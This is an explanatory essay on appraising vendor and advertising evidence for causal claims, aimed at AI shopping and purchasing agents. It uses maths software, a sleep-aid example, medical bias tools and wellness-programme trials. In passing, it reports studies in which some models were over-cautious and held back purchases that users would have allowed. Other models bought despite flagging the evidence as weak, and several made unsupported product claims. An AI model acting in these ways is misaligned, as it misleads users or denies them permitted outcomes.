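# Training AI agents to appraise causal claims in vendor and advertising evidence

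## What an assistant has to judge when the seller supplies the evidence

Organisations that sell products often back them with evidence such as trials, customer surveys, before-and-after figures, and comparisons of users with non-users. Appraising that evidence means judging how far it supports the claim that the product causes the benefit. Medicine has formal tools for this, but most buyers elsewhere have relied on common sense. AI systems now read some of this evidence too. Here, an assistant is an AI system that reads, advises or buys on a user's behalf, and an agent is an assistant that takes the actions itself. A seller is anyone who gains when people believe the claim, whether a vendor, an advertiser or a paid promoter.

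Suppose a school principal asks an agent to choose maths software for 300 struggling pupils, and to buy it if the evidence is good enough. The agent finds a press release, *Students Who Use Math Tool for 30 Minutes per Week* (2022), from the testing organisation NWEA. It reports a study of more than 180,000 pupils in 649 schools on MAP Accelerator, which NWEA developed with the education non-profit Khan Academy. Among pupils who used the tool for 30 minutes a week, test-score gains were on average 19% larger than projected, and scores rose in every grade. Both organisations are sellers in the sense above, whether or not they are non-profits. The agent has to judge whether this evidence is good enough to justify buying the software.

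A person no longer has to complete purchases of this kind. OpenAI's Dots, a set of personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI opened them on 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month; they had previously required a $100 plan. An agent with authority to pay may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas the user can still catch a mistake if the assistant only summarises the press release.

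### What a causal claim compares

A causal claim is a statement that using a product changes an outcome, compared with not using it. The ideal comparison would be between each pupil's score with the software and the same pupil's score in the same year without it. Nobody can observe both scores, so every study has to use a substitute for the missing one.

An agent also has to check what the product was compared with. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils in the comparison grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included rival maths programs. The trial therefore estimates the gain over what the schools already had, which is probably what the principal wants to know. A Khan Academy evidence page, *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains* (Grimaldi),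 opens with a gain of 0.44 to 0.47 standard deviations in a randomised trial in India. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; a gain of 0.45 would lift an average pupil to about the 67th percentile.) According to the page, the control group also had Khan Academy, but no supervisor to make sure that pupils used it. The figure therefore measures the benefit of adding the supervisor, and an agent would be wrong to read it as the benefit of the software, even if the trial was well run.

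Most sellers' evidence compares users with non-users, and that comparison mixes two quantities. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in the textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal*, separate them with an identity:

observed difference between users and non-users = average effect on the users + the difference that would have existed anyway

In symbols, let Y1 be a person's outcome with the product and Y0 the same person's outcome without it. Then:

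avg(Y1 among users) − avg(Y0 among non-users) = avg(Y1 − Y0 among users) + (avg(Y0 among users) − avg(Y0 among non-users))

The identity holds by arithmetic, since the right-hand side only adds and subtracts the users' average Y0. Economists call the last term selection bias. The chapter's example is a US health survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had stayed in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. Read as a causal effect, this difference would mean that hospital stays worsen health by about 0.7 points. If a hospital stay actually improves health by 0.2 points, then, by the identity, the hospital group would have averaged 0.9 points worse than the other group without treatment, which is plausible for people ill enough to be admitted. The survey results are consistent both with this explanation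 and with one in which hospitals do harm.

Randomisation, letting chance decide who gets the product, removes the second term on average. A coin toss has no connection with a pupil's motivation, parents or teacher, so the two groups would have the same expected score without the software. Luck can still put the keener pupils in one group, but such imbalances shrink as the groups grow, and the margin of error accounts for them. Peng Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that this is a much stronger guarantee than balancing recorded traits, which is all statistical adjustment can do. Ding adds that the selection terms can be arbitrarily large without randomisation.

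The protection lasts only while the researchers keep to the design. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, proves the same result and then warns that trials still suffer from selection bias when people do not follow the protocol. If half the pupils randomly assigned the software never open it, and the analyst drops them, the remaining pupils are self-selected.

### Three common flaws

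Confounding is a difference between the compared groups, other than the product, that also affects the outcome. For example, people who own expensive running shoes finish races sooner, but they also train more. Confounding is the usual reason the second term of the identity is not zero. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Yamkovenko, Khan Academy's own head of efficacy research, lists four sources of confounding in school software: lasting differences between pupils, changes in a pupil's circumstances (such as a new tutor), lasting differences between teachers, and changes in what a teacher does.

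Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, means showing the favourable trials, outcomes or subgroups and leaving out the rest. A restaurant does this when it frames its five best reviews and not the other two hundred. Every framed review can be genuine, so checking them one by one will not expose the problem.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome the user cares about. For example, a toothpaste advertisement might show whiter teeth when the buyer wants fewer fillings. The maths release does this to a lesser degree by reporting scores on MAP Growth, NWEA's own test, which also sets the exercises each pupil receives in the program. The principal may care more about the state examination, or about whether pupils can cope with algebra two years later. MAP Growth may well predict both, but showing that requires separate evidence.

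### How far to discount

To discount evidence is to move one's belief less than the evidence would justify at face value, by an amount that fits its flaws. Bayes' rule makes "an amount that fits" precise. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an assistant starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a product works, a probability of 20%. If it then reads evidence with a Bayes factor of 4, the odds become 4 to 4 and the probability rises to 50%.

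A flaw usually weakens evidence by raising the "if it is false" half of the ratio, because it makes good-looking evidence easy to get for a product that does nothing. The numbers below are invented, and all start from the same 20%. In the last row, the seller measured twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and published one success.

| What the seller shows | Chance of seeing it if the product works | Chance if it does not | Bayes factor | Belief afterwards |
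|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable randomised trial, fully reported | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| Users doing better than non-users | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| One favourable outcome out of twenty, the rest unmentioned | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |

An assistant that takes the last two rows at face value ends at 80% in both cases. One that ignores all evidence from sellers uses a Bayes factor of 1 throughout and stays at 20%, so it makes its largest mistake on the good trial. A seller's motive is a reason to ask how likely the evidence would be if the product were useless, but it does not answer that question.

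In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly tagged products in a mock online shop and had three models from that year choose among them. A "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. This is a crude form of suspicion, because the tag shows that someone paid for the placement, not whether the product's evidence is sound.

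Some of the seller's evidence is sound. Grimaldi's page lists five randomised trials ahead of the weaker studies and labels each group by strength. One of the trials, with nearly 11,000 pupils, found gains of 0.12 to 0.22 standard deviations from a year-long programme built on Khan Academy. The Tennessee trial, which research councils and a foundation funded, found a smaller benefit. Giving pupils the program raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost at roughly $15 per pupil per year, or $4,500 for the principal's 300 pupils. One-to-one tutoring raises scores by much more, about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil. An agent that rejected the whole case because Khan Academy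 had an interest in it could deprive the school of a modest but real improvement at low cost.

### The abilities the task needs

An assistant needs at least four abilities to reach a fair answer: noticing the flaw, judging how much it matters, noticing what is missing, and basing its recommendation on that judgement. It can have some of these and lack the others.

Noticing the flaw is probably the easiest skill to learn from text, because "correlation is not causation" appears everywhere. In the press release, the clue is the phrase about 30 minutes of use, since pupils who reach that level may have keener teachers or more help at home. Khan Academy (2023) conceded this in a later brief, calling the findings "only weak causal evidence" even after adjustment for prior achievement and reading ability. But an assistant could attach the same warning to every non-randomized study, and the principal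 cannot tell from the warning alone whether the true gain is most of the advertised one or none of it.

To judge how much the flaw matters, an assistant has to estimate its size, and the maths case is especially useful because several estimates exist for the same product. The 2022 study found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for pupils who used the program as recommended. Eames and colleagues, in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), followed over 200,000 pupils for three years with a stricter design. They compared the same teacher's classes between years when the classes practised more and years when they practised less. They also left each pupil's own minutes out of the class average, so that a keen pupil's extra practice could not be mistaken for an effect of the software. At typical use, about 11 minutes a week, the gain was 0.031 standard deviations. At the recommended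 30 minutes, they projected a gain of 0.085, about a third of the 2022 figure.

The Tennessee pupils averaged about 30 extra minutes of practice a week, and their gain of 0.06 to 0.08 is close to that projection. The match is imprecise evidence, because those pupils were below grade level and the comparison grades had other software. Still, it suggests that the stricter study was roughly right and that the 2022 figure was about three times too high. Neither study was randomised, so a rule that treated all non-randomised studies alike would misjudge one of them.

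Noticing what is missing is harder, because nothing on the page points to it. The press release gives the total number of pupils and the gains of those who reached 30 minutes a week, but not how many reached it. Laurence Holt gave the figure as 4.7% in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. For a principal buying for 300 pupils, that would be about 14. To ask for the figure, an assistant has to know roughly what a complete report contains and compare the press release with that. The same habit would help with Grimaldi's page, which presents "a selection" of studies. From the work by Eames and colleagues, it includes the gains of 0.09 to 0.18 standard deviations for pupils who add 30 minutes a week or 60 skills a year, but omits the gain of 0.031 at typical use.

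In a milder case, the seller discloses the less favourable figures but emphasises a higher one. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, says at the start that he wants to "anchor on" 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of participation, and reports the Tennessee figures of 0.06 and 0.08 further down. He gives his reasons for this choice. But many pupils leave remedial lessons during the year, some because their scores improve, so a school deciding whom to enrol should probably plan around the lower numbers. If an assistant's summary gave only the 0.14, it would omit figures that Khan disclosed.

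An assistant that reads a seller's evidence carefully can still mislead the user by adding claims that no seller made. In *CARTBench* (2026), a benchmark of shopping advice, most of the core failures were unsupported product claims or unjustified promises that a product would suit the user. Every model tested made both errors.

Finally, the judgement has to govern what the assistant recommends or buys. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested this with sixteen models acting as shopping agents for clothes and hotels, varying one feature of each purchase at a time. In the weak-evidence cases, either the product information did not address the shopper's stated concern or the reviews disagreed about it. The models often decided to buy anyway, and in 60% of those decisions the same model had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. A correct written appraisal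 therefore does not guarantee a sensible purchase. The weak evidence concerned things like the fit of a shoe, not causal flaws, so the experiment cannot show how often an agent would spot confounding and then ignore it.

A separate, cheaper model that checked only whether the evidence was sufficient stopped all of these purchases and seldom interrupted a well-supported one. Shimizu and colleagues tested this check on tidy summaries of evidence, not on live shops. They also measured over-caution by asking fifteen people how far they would let an agent go without checking back. The models that best resisted weak evidence were also the most over-cautious by that standard, holding back from purchases that people would have allowed.

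## How medicine appraises evidence: RoB 2, ROBINS-I and GRADE

Drug companies run many of the trials of their own drugs, so medical reviewers have long had to appraise evidence from sellers. They do much of this in systematic reviews, which gather every study the reviewers can find on a question and combine the results by a method chosen in advance. Reviewers can assess risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result in one direction, using RoB 2 for results from randomised trials and ROBINS-I for results from non-randomised studies. They then use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how confident they can be in an estimated effect given all the studies on the question.

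An invented case will show how the tools fit together. A company sells a sleep aid, and a user asks an assistant whether it would help them sleep longer. The company's dossier has three exhibits:

- a buyer survey, in which 60% of 2,000 current customers report sleeping well, against 40% of 2,000 people who have never bought the product;
- a sleep trial, in which 60 poor sleepers took the product or a placebo, at random, for four weeks, and those on the product slept 25 minutes longer a night (with a 95% confidence interval, the usual margin of error, of 2 to 48 minutes);
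- a hormone trial, in which 200 people took the product or a placebo, at random, and the product raised evening levels of melatonin, a hormone linked to sleep, by 30%.

A public trial register lists four other completed sleep trials of the product, with 400 participants in all and no results. The dossier does not mention these trials.

### RoB 2: one result from a randomised trial

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, recommends using RoB 2 to assess the randomised trials in its reviews. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. Each assessment covers one result rather than the whole trial, because a trial can count deaths reliably but measure pain badly.

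The assessor first decides whether to assess the effect of being assigned the product or the effect of taking it. Most reviews concern assignment, which suits a health service deciding what to offer. Someone deciding whether to take a pill may care more about the effect of taking it. The usual shortcut for estimating that effect is to analyse only the people who kept taking the pills, but this brings back self-selection.

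The assessor then works through five domains:

1. Randomisation. Chance should set the order of assignments, and recruiters should have no way to foresee the next one. A recruiter who holds a translucent envelope up to a bright light can steer healthier patients into one group.
2. Deviations from the intended treatment. Participants who know that they are in the comparison group may seek out another remedy. The assessor also checks that the analysis kept everyone in the group to which chance assigned them.
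3. Missing outcome data. People who are doing badly may stop coming to appointments, and the remaining participants then look healthier than the full group.
4. Measurement of the outcome. Anyone who knows who got the product may rate its results more kindly.
5. Selection of the reported result. The assessor compares the published figure with an analysis plan that the researchers finalised before they saw the outcome data, and looks for signs that they picked it from several measurements or analyses.

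Each domain has a set of signalling questions, mostly about matters of fact. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. The assessor gives a reason for each answer and, where possible, a short quotation from the trial report. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement for the domain: low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk. The assessor can overrule the algorithm but has to explain why. The overall judgement for the result is the worst one given to any domain, though "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk.

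Some of the answers take thought. Higgins and colleagues reject any fixed threshold for how much missing data is too much, although reviewers have traditionally treated a loss of under 5% as small and over 20% as large. In their example, the product group has 1,000 people and outcomes are known for 900, of whom 18 (2%) died. If 20 of the 100 missing people also died, the death rate for the whole group was 3.8%, nearly double.

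The rules for missing information are especially relevant to an assistant that has to notice what a seller left out. Trial reports normally state how many people dropped out, so an assessor should worry if that figure is missing. Other questions are about signs of a particular problem, and if the report mentions none, the assessor treats this as no evidence of the problem. Assessors can also infer missing details from context. For example, Higgins and colleagues think it may be reasonable to answer "probably yes" on allocation concealment if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator, even when the report omits the details.

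Suppose the full report of the sleep trial describes a computer-generated sequence, identical bottles from an outside pharmacy, wrist monitors to record sleep, and 58 of 60 participants finishing. Suppose too that the registered plan named sleep time at four weeks as the main outcome. The trial would then be at low risk of bias in every domain, and the hormone trial might be too. RoB 2 includes a question on whether the researchers measured the outcome by an appropriate method, but a good blood test is an appropriate way to measure melatonin. The tool doesn't cover whether melatonin was the right thing to measure or whether four other trials exist, so both exhibits can pass RoB 2 and still mislead the user.

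### ROBINS-I: comparison with the trial one would have run

The buyer survey should be appraised with ROBINS-I. The tool dates from 2016, and Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) describe its latest revision in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*. The revision has six domains: confounding, classification of who received the product, selection of participants, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result.

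Before they assess any study, reviewers list the important confounders for the topic. For a sleep aid, these might include how well people slept beforehand, shift work, caffeine, income, and anything else they were doing to sleep better. Making the list in advance matters because a company's list tends to contain whatever the company happened to measure.

For each study, the reviewers then describe its target trial, the hypothetical randomised trial whose result the study would match, apart from chance, if the study had no bias. The target trial need not be ethical or practical, so it could assign people to start smoking. For the buyer survey, it would take adults who had never used the sleep aid, assign half at random to start using it that night, and ask everyone about their sleep some months later.

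Comparing the survey with this trial reveals two problems. Customers chose the product themselves, so confounding is possible. The survey also covers only current customers, whereas the target trial would have counted people who gave up after a week because the product did nothing for them. Epidemiologists call this omission prevalent user bias, which belongs to the selection domain. Sterne and colleagues give a medical example of selection that is easier to miss. Many studies of folic acid and spinal defects in babies included only live births. Both the supplement and the defects affect whether a pregnancy ends in a live birth, so leaving out the other pregnancies distorted the comparison.

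The classification domain covers a related error. Suppose a study compares patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who wait. Anyone in the surgery group must have survived until the operation, so the group includes no deaths between diagnosis and surgery, and surgery looks safer than it is.

The confounding domain has four main questions for studies that compare people who started the product with people who did not, whatever either group did later:

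- Did the researchers control for all the important confounders?
- Did they measure those confounders well?
- Did they wrongly control for something that the product itself could have changed? (Adjusting for daytime tiredness, for instance, could remove part of the sleep aid's real benefit.)
- Is there other evidence of serious confounding, for example from a negative control, which is a comparison that should show no effect? If the sleep aid's buyers also had fewer cavities, they probably differed from non-buyers in ways that had nothing to do with the product.

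Even an excellent study can be rated no better than "low risk of bias except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding". The other levels are moderate, serious and critical risk. Reviewers should generally exclude results at critical risk from their analysis.

ROBINS-I opens with a short triage. The assessor records whether the researchers made any attempt to control for confounding and, if not, whether the potential for confounding is large enough to set the result aside. The company made no attempt, and the potential is large, so the assessor rates the survey at critical risk of bias without assessing the six domains. If the company had adjusted for age and sex, the assessor would have done the full assessment and found that the company had not adjusted for earlier sleep, probably the most important confounder.

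An assessor can also predict the direction of the bias. People buy sleep aids because they sleep badly, which would make the product look worse than it is. But customers may have more money and better routines, and the unhappy ones have left, both of which would make it look better. Since these biases run in opposite directions, the right option on the form is "unpredictable".

### GRADE: all the evidence on one outcome

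A GRADE rating covers all the studies of one outcome. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A 2025 series in the BMJ sets out a simplified version called Core GRADE. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) start randomised trials at high, and start non-randomised studies at low because some confounding may remain after any adjustment. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

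Reviewers use the RoB 2 and ROBINS-I judgements to decide whether to lower the rating for risk of bias. They usually lower it if flawed studies dominate the evidence, which might mean that those studies carry more than 55% or 65% of the weight in the combined result. If there are enough sound studies for a comparison, reviewers check whether the flawed ones gave different results. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, trials at high risk of bias showed hospital stays 4.4 days shorter, and those at low risk showed stays only 1.0 day shorter, so the reviewers relied on the low-risk trials. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, trials at low and high risk found similar reductions in the time to full feeding, 4.2 and 3.5 days, so the reviewers used them all and did not lower the rating. Excluding every flawed trial would have discarded good evidence on colostrum, because trials at high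 risk of bias do not always give biased results.

Inconsistency means that studies disagree without a good explanation. Sellers sometimes explain a disappointing result by pointing to a subgroup that did benefit, and *Core GRADE 3* (2025) has criteria for judging such claims. A subgroup effect is more credible if the subgroups are compared within the same trials, if chance would rarely produce the difference, and if the researchers had predicted the difference and its direction as one of only a few hypotheses.

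Imprecision means the margin of error is too wide for a firm conclusion. Under one approach in *Core GRADE 2* (2025), reviewers choose the smallest difference that would matter to a patient and lower the rating if the 95% confidence interval crosses it.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies in the people, the product, the comparison or the outcome. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) consider differences between people a weak reason to lower the rating, since relative effects seldom vary much between groups. Comparisons need more care. For example, eight trials of newer antipsychotics used the older drug haloperidol at 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose, which made the new drugs' side effects look mild.

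Surrogate endpoints also fall under indirectness, and are the most likely reason to lower the rating by two levels. The reduction depends on how likely the outcome that matters is to change when the surrogate changes. If a trial in people with kidney failure measured calcium and phosphate in the blood instead of fractures, Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels, but perhaps by only one if it measured bone density, which may predict fractures better.

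Publication bias arises when studies go unpublished because of their results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared favourable. Reviewers can lower the rating of the evidence even without proof of missing trials, for instance when all the available studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

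Reviewers can also raise the certainty rating, mainly for non-randomised studies. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists three reasons to do so: large effects, dose-response gradients, and plausible remaining biases that run against the effect. Core GRADE keeps only the first two. Under its thresholds, a well-conducted study can gain one level if the product at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if the risk changes more than fivefold, because few confounders are strong enough to produce such ratios. Studies of sudden infant death, for example, found that the odds of it were about 4.5 times higher for babies who slept on their fronts, which is enough to gain one level.

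A dose-response gradient, in which more of the product goes with more of the effect, can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Likewise, pupils who practise more with the maths software may gain more because they are keener.

The third reason would apply if every likely bias made the product look worse and its users still did better. If sleep-aid customers had slept worse than other people beforehand and were otherwise identical, their better sleep now would be stronger evidence that the product works. The survey does not qualify, because other biases favour the product.

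The table shows where each flaw belongs.

| Flaw | RoB 2 | ROBINS-I | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Randomisation domain, if the randomisation failed | Confounding domain | Low starting level for non-randomised studies, then risk of bias |
| Favourable figure picked from several within a study | Selection of the reported result | Selection of the reported result, including subgroups | Risk of bias |
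| Whole trials, or outcomes within them, left out | Not covered | Not covered | Publication bias |
| Surrogate endpoint | Not covered | Not covered; the guidance excludes it explicitly | Indirectness |

### Grading the sleep aid

For the sleep trial, suppose that 15 extra minutes a night is the smallest gain worth having. The evidence starts at high certainty. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 48 minutes, which includes 15, so the rating drops to moderate. The four trials without results involved nearly seven times as many people, enough to change the answer, so publication bias lowers the rating again, to low.

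The hormone trial gives precise, well-controlled evidence that the product raises melatonin. But the user asked about sleep, and the company offers no evidence that a 30% rise in melatonin leads to longer sleep. This indirectness lowers the rating by two levels, from high to low. Good evidence linking melatonin to longer sleep might justify lowering it by only one level.

The buyer survey starts at low certainty and falls to very low, the lowest rating, because of its critical risk of bias. Customers were 1.5 times as likely as non-customers to report sleeping well, short of the twofold difference needed to raise the rating, and a study with such serious flaws would not be eligible for an increase anyway.

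| Exhibit | Starts at | Reasons to lower the rating | Certainty that the product lengthens sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer survey | Low | Risk of bias | Very low |
| Sleep trial | High | Imprecision, publication bias | Low |
| Hormone trial | High | Indirectness (two levels) | Low |

Three weak exhibits do not add up to strong evidence, so the assistant should base its answer mainly on the sleep trial, the only exhibit that measured sleep in a fair comparison. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* summarises GRADE's standard wording for each level of certainty. A treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty, and "may" reduce it at low certainty, while at very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". The assistant could tell the user that the product may lengthen sleep, and that the company has not shown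 the results of four of its trials.

That answer is fair, but it leaves out how far to discount the 25 minutes. Suppose the results of the four missing trials came to light and showed an average gain of 2 minutes. Weighting by the number of participants, the average over all five trials would be:

(60 × 25 + 400 × 2) ÷ 460 = 5 minutes

GRADE rates how sure one can be of an estimate but does not correct the estimate. An assistant that had only lowered its confidence in the 25-minute figure would still have given the user a number five times too high.

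The same steps protect a sound product. If the company had published all five trials and they showed an average gain of 25 minutes, the confidence interval would narrow to roughly 17 to 33 minutes, all above 15. The register would show that no trial was missing. The rating could then stay at high, even though the company paid for every trial.

### How far trained reviewers agree

The tools do not work mechanically, and two trained people often reach different judgements on the same trial. Slides from a Cochrane workshop (2018) list "modest agreement rates" among the problems with the tool that RoB 2 replaced. RoB 2 has more detailed questions and an algorithm, but Guyatt and colleagues report that studies have found low agreement between its users too, which they attribute partly to its complexity. They also report that teams often used the 2016 version of ROBINS-I incorrectly and misunderstood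 its questions.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each rate 70% of trials as low risk and 30% as high, and they agree on 66% of the trials. Two people assigning ratings at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.66 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.19.

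Some of the disagreement comes from the final step, in which reviewers combine their answers. Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews that set different thresholds for rating a study as high-risk. The threshold was one high-risk item in a review of stomach-acid drugs, two out of seven in a review of red meat, and three out of eight in a review of antipsychotics and fractures. A study with two high-risk items would therefore be rated high-risk in the first two reviews but not in the third, even if everyone agreed on every item. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and a higher one questionable, but they cannot settle the matter with data. They write of how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

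To manage the problem, Cochrane recommends that two people ideally make GRADE ratings independently and then reach a consensus. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* says that the new algorithms should make assessments more reliable. Guyatt and colleagues favour ROBUST-RCT, a simpler alternative to RoB 2, though reviewers have little experience with it so far.

A single reviewer's judgement is therefore an unreliable answer key for training an assistant. A model that disagrees with one expert may be wrong, or it may have made a choice that another expert would share.

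### What an advert leaves out

Now suppose the user has seen only an advert with the line "Clinically shown to raise your sleep hormone by 30%". An assessor using RoB 2 would have to answer "no information" to nearly every question. The same would happen with an equally short advert for an excellent product, so the tool cannot separate good evidence from bad from the advert alone.

The tools are designed to be used with a full report of each study. Sterne and colleagues want assessors to use as much information as they can get, including protocols, analysis plans, register entries, regulators' documents and letters from the researchers. An agent with web access could look for most of these, and finding them will often improve its answer more than thinking further about the advert's wording.

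Judging selective reporting also requires a plan that the researchers wrote before they saw the results. Drug trials often have one in a public register. Non-randomised studies rarely have a public plan, so Sterne and colleagues expect few of them to be rated low risk in that domain. They suggest checking whether the methods section describes measurements that the results section leaves out. An advert has neither section, so a reader can't tell whether a vendor asked customers one question or asked twenty and published one answer.

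Finally, a GRADE rating depends on the quality of the search behind it. Trial registers help, but an entry without results is ambiguous. Guyatt and colleagues note that 118 of 400 randomly chosen trials on the US register ClinicalTrials.gov had no public results four years after completion. Even public results can be easy to miss. A review of one group of drugs for chronic hives found that 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese. And a company that sells mattresses or office software may never have registered a study. An assistant appraising such a company's claims can report that it found no independent evidence, which is different from reporting that the product does not work.

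### Checklists as a model for an assistant

These tools help an assistant by breaking the vague question of whether evidence is any good into smaller questions whose answers someone else can check. If an assistant records that the company did not adjust for earlier sleep, and quotes the relevant passage, the user can look it up. The questions also prompt the assistant to look for things that nobody mentioned, such as the people who dropped out. The work suits software because a full RoB 2 assessment can take reviewers hours, far longer than most shoppers would spend evaluating a sleep aid.

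Checklists also keep suspicion tied to the evidence. The five domains of RoB 2 are fixed and none covers who paid for the trial, so reviewers judge a company's trial by the same questions as a university's. GRADE does treat funding as a reason to suspect missing trials, and Cochrane's *Spotlight On Bias* mentions a separate tool for conflicts of interest that is still in development. An assistant that followed this approach would have less excuse to dismiss a good trial because of its sponsor.

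The objection is that the forms only organise judgement the assessor must already have. ROBINS-I has a space for important confounders, but the assessor has to know that shift work affects sleep. GRADE lets the assessor lower the certainty rating by one or two levels for a surrogate outcome, but choosing between them requires knowledge of hormones and sleep. The assessor can even override the algorithms. Sterne and colleagues say they want "transparency and reasonableness rather than mechanistic adherence" to the wording of the tool. A model could fill in every box fluently and still get the central answers wrong, and the neat form might make its mistakes more convincing.

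The low agreement between trained reviewers partly supports this objection. But two reviewers who fill in the same form can find the question on which they differ and go back to the trial report, which they could not do if each had given only an overall impression. An assistant's errors could be corrected in the same way, provided its written answers were the real basis for its conclusion.

A buyer also needs a numerical estimate of how far a change in a surrogate carries over to the outcome that matters, which the tools were never designed to supply. Guyatt and colleagues considered having reviewers model this, but left it out of Core GRADE because they expected little gain in rigour. That may be sensible for a guideline panel, whose members can discuss the question. But an agent deciding whether a sleep aid is worth $30 a month has to estimate how much extra sleep it provides, because 5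 minutes and 25 minutes may lead to different decisions.

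## A confounded comparison: workplace wellness programmes

Unlike the sleep aid's buyer survey, which was invented, workplace wellness programmes provide a real case of confounding. Researchers ran both the flawed comparison and a randomised trial on the same employees. The programmes typically combine a health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and classes on topics such as exercise, diet or stopping smoking. Employers buy them partly because they hope to lower medical bills. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, reports in *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* that the US industry's revenue tripled after 2010 to $8 billion.

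### Three dollars back for every dollar spent

The best-known figure in favour of the programmes comes from Baicker, Cutler and Song (2010), in *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings*. They began with more than 100 studies, dropped those without a clear programme or a comparison group, and kept 36. On average, medical costs fell by about $3.27 and absence costs by about $2.73 for every dollar spent on the programmes.

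Baicker and colleagues, who were Harvard researchers rather than vendors, stated the main weakness themselves. Joining was almost always voluntary, so healthier employees may have been more likely to join. As a check, they looked separately at the nine medical-cost studies with the best comparison groups and found a similar return, $3.36. But only some of these were randomised trials. The others compared participants with non-participants who were typically matched by age and sex. Two women of 45 can differ a great deal in how much they care about their health, so the check could not rule out that healthier employees were more likely to join.

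The headline saving of $3.27 per dollar spent also depends on how the average is calculated. It is the average of the separate studies' ratios, so a cheap programme with a very high ratio can pull it up. Dividing the programmes' average saving of $358 per employee per year by their average cost of $144 gives about $2.50 per dollar.

### The Illinois trial

In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) tested the claim at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. They invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 enrolled by completing a survey. They then randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a group that could join a new wellness programme, iThrive, and 1,534 to a control group that could not. The programme ran for two years and had the usual components, along with paid time off to attend and rewards of $50 to $650 for completing everything. The researchers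 published their analysis plan in advance. They also obtained insurance claims, gym entry records and local race results, so they did not have to rely only on employees' own reports.

In the first year, 56% of the employees who could join iThrive completed the screening and questionnaire (the "participants" below). Jones and colleagues (2019) show that they already differed from non-participants before the programme existed. Participants' medical bills had averaged $433 a month, compared with $548 for non-participants. They had visited the gym 7.7 times a year, compared with 5.6, and 15.7% had run in a local race, compared with 6.8%. But they had also taken slightly more sick leave, so an assistant that knew only that healthier people tend to join would have guessed wrong about absences.

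The programme itself changed very little. In the first year, only two of 42 outcomes differed significantly between the randomised groups. Employees with access to iThrive were more likely to report ever having had a health screening and to believe that management prioritised health and safety. The effect on opinions of management faded in the second year. After 30 months, the programme still had no significant effect on medical spending, sick leave, promotions, gym visits or race entries.

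*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) added clinical measurements from the same trial. After two years, it found no significant effect on weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. More employees in the iThrive group had a primary care doctor (92%, against 86%). The iThrive group also rated their own risk of problems such as high cholesterol as lower, so a vendor could have collected sincere testimonials from them even though their test results were no better.

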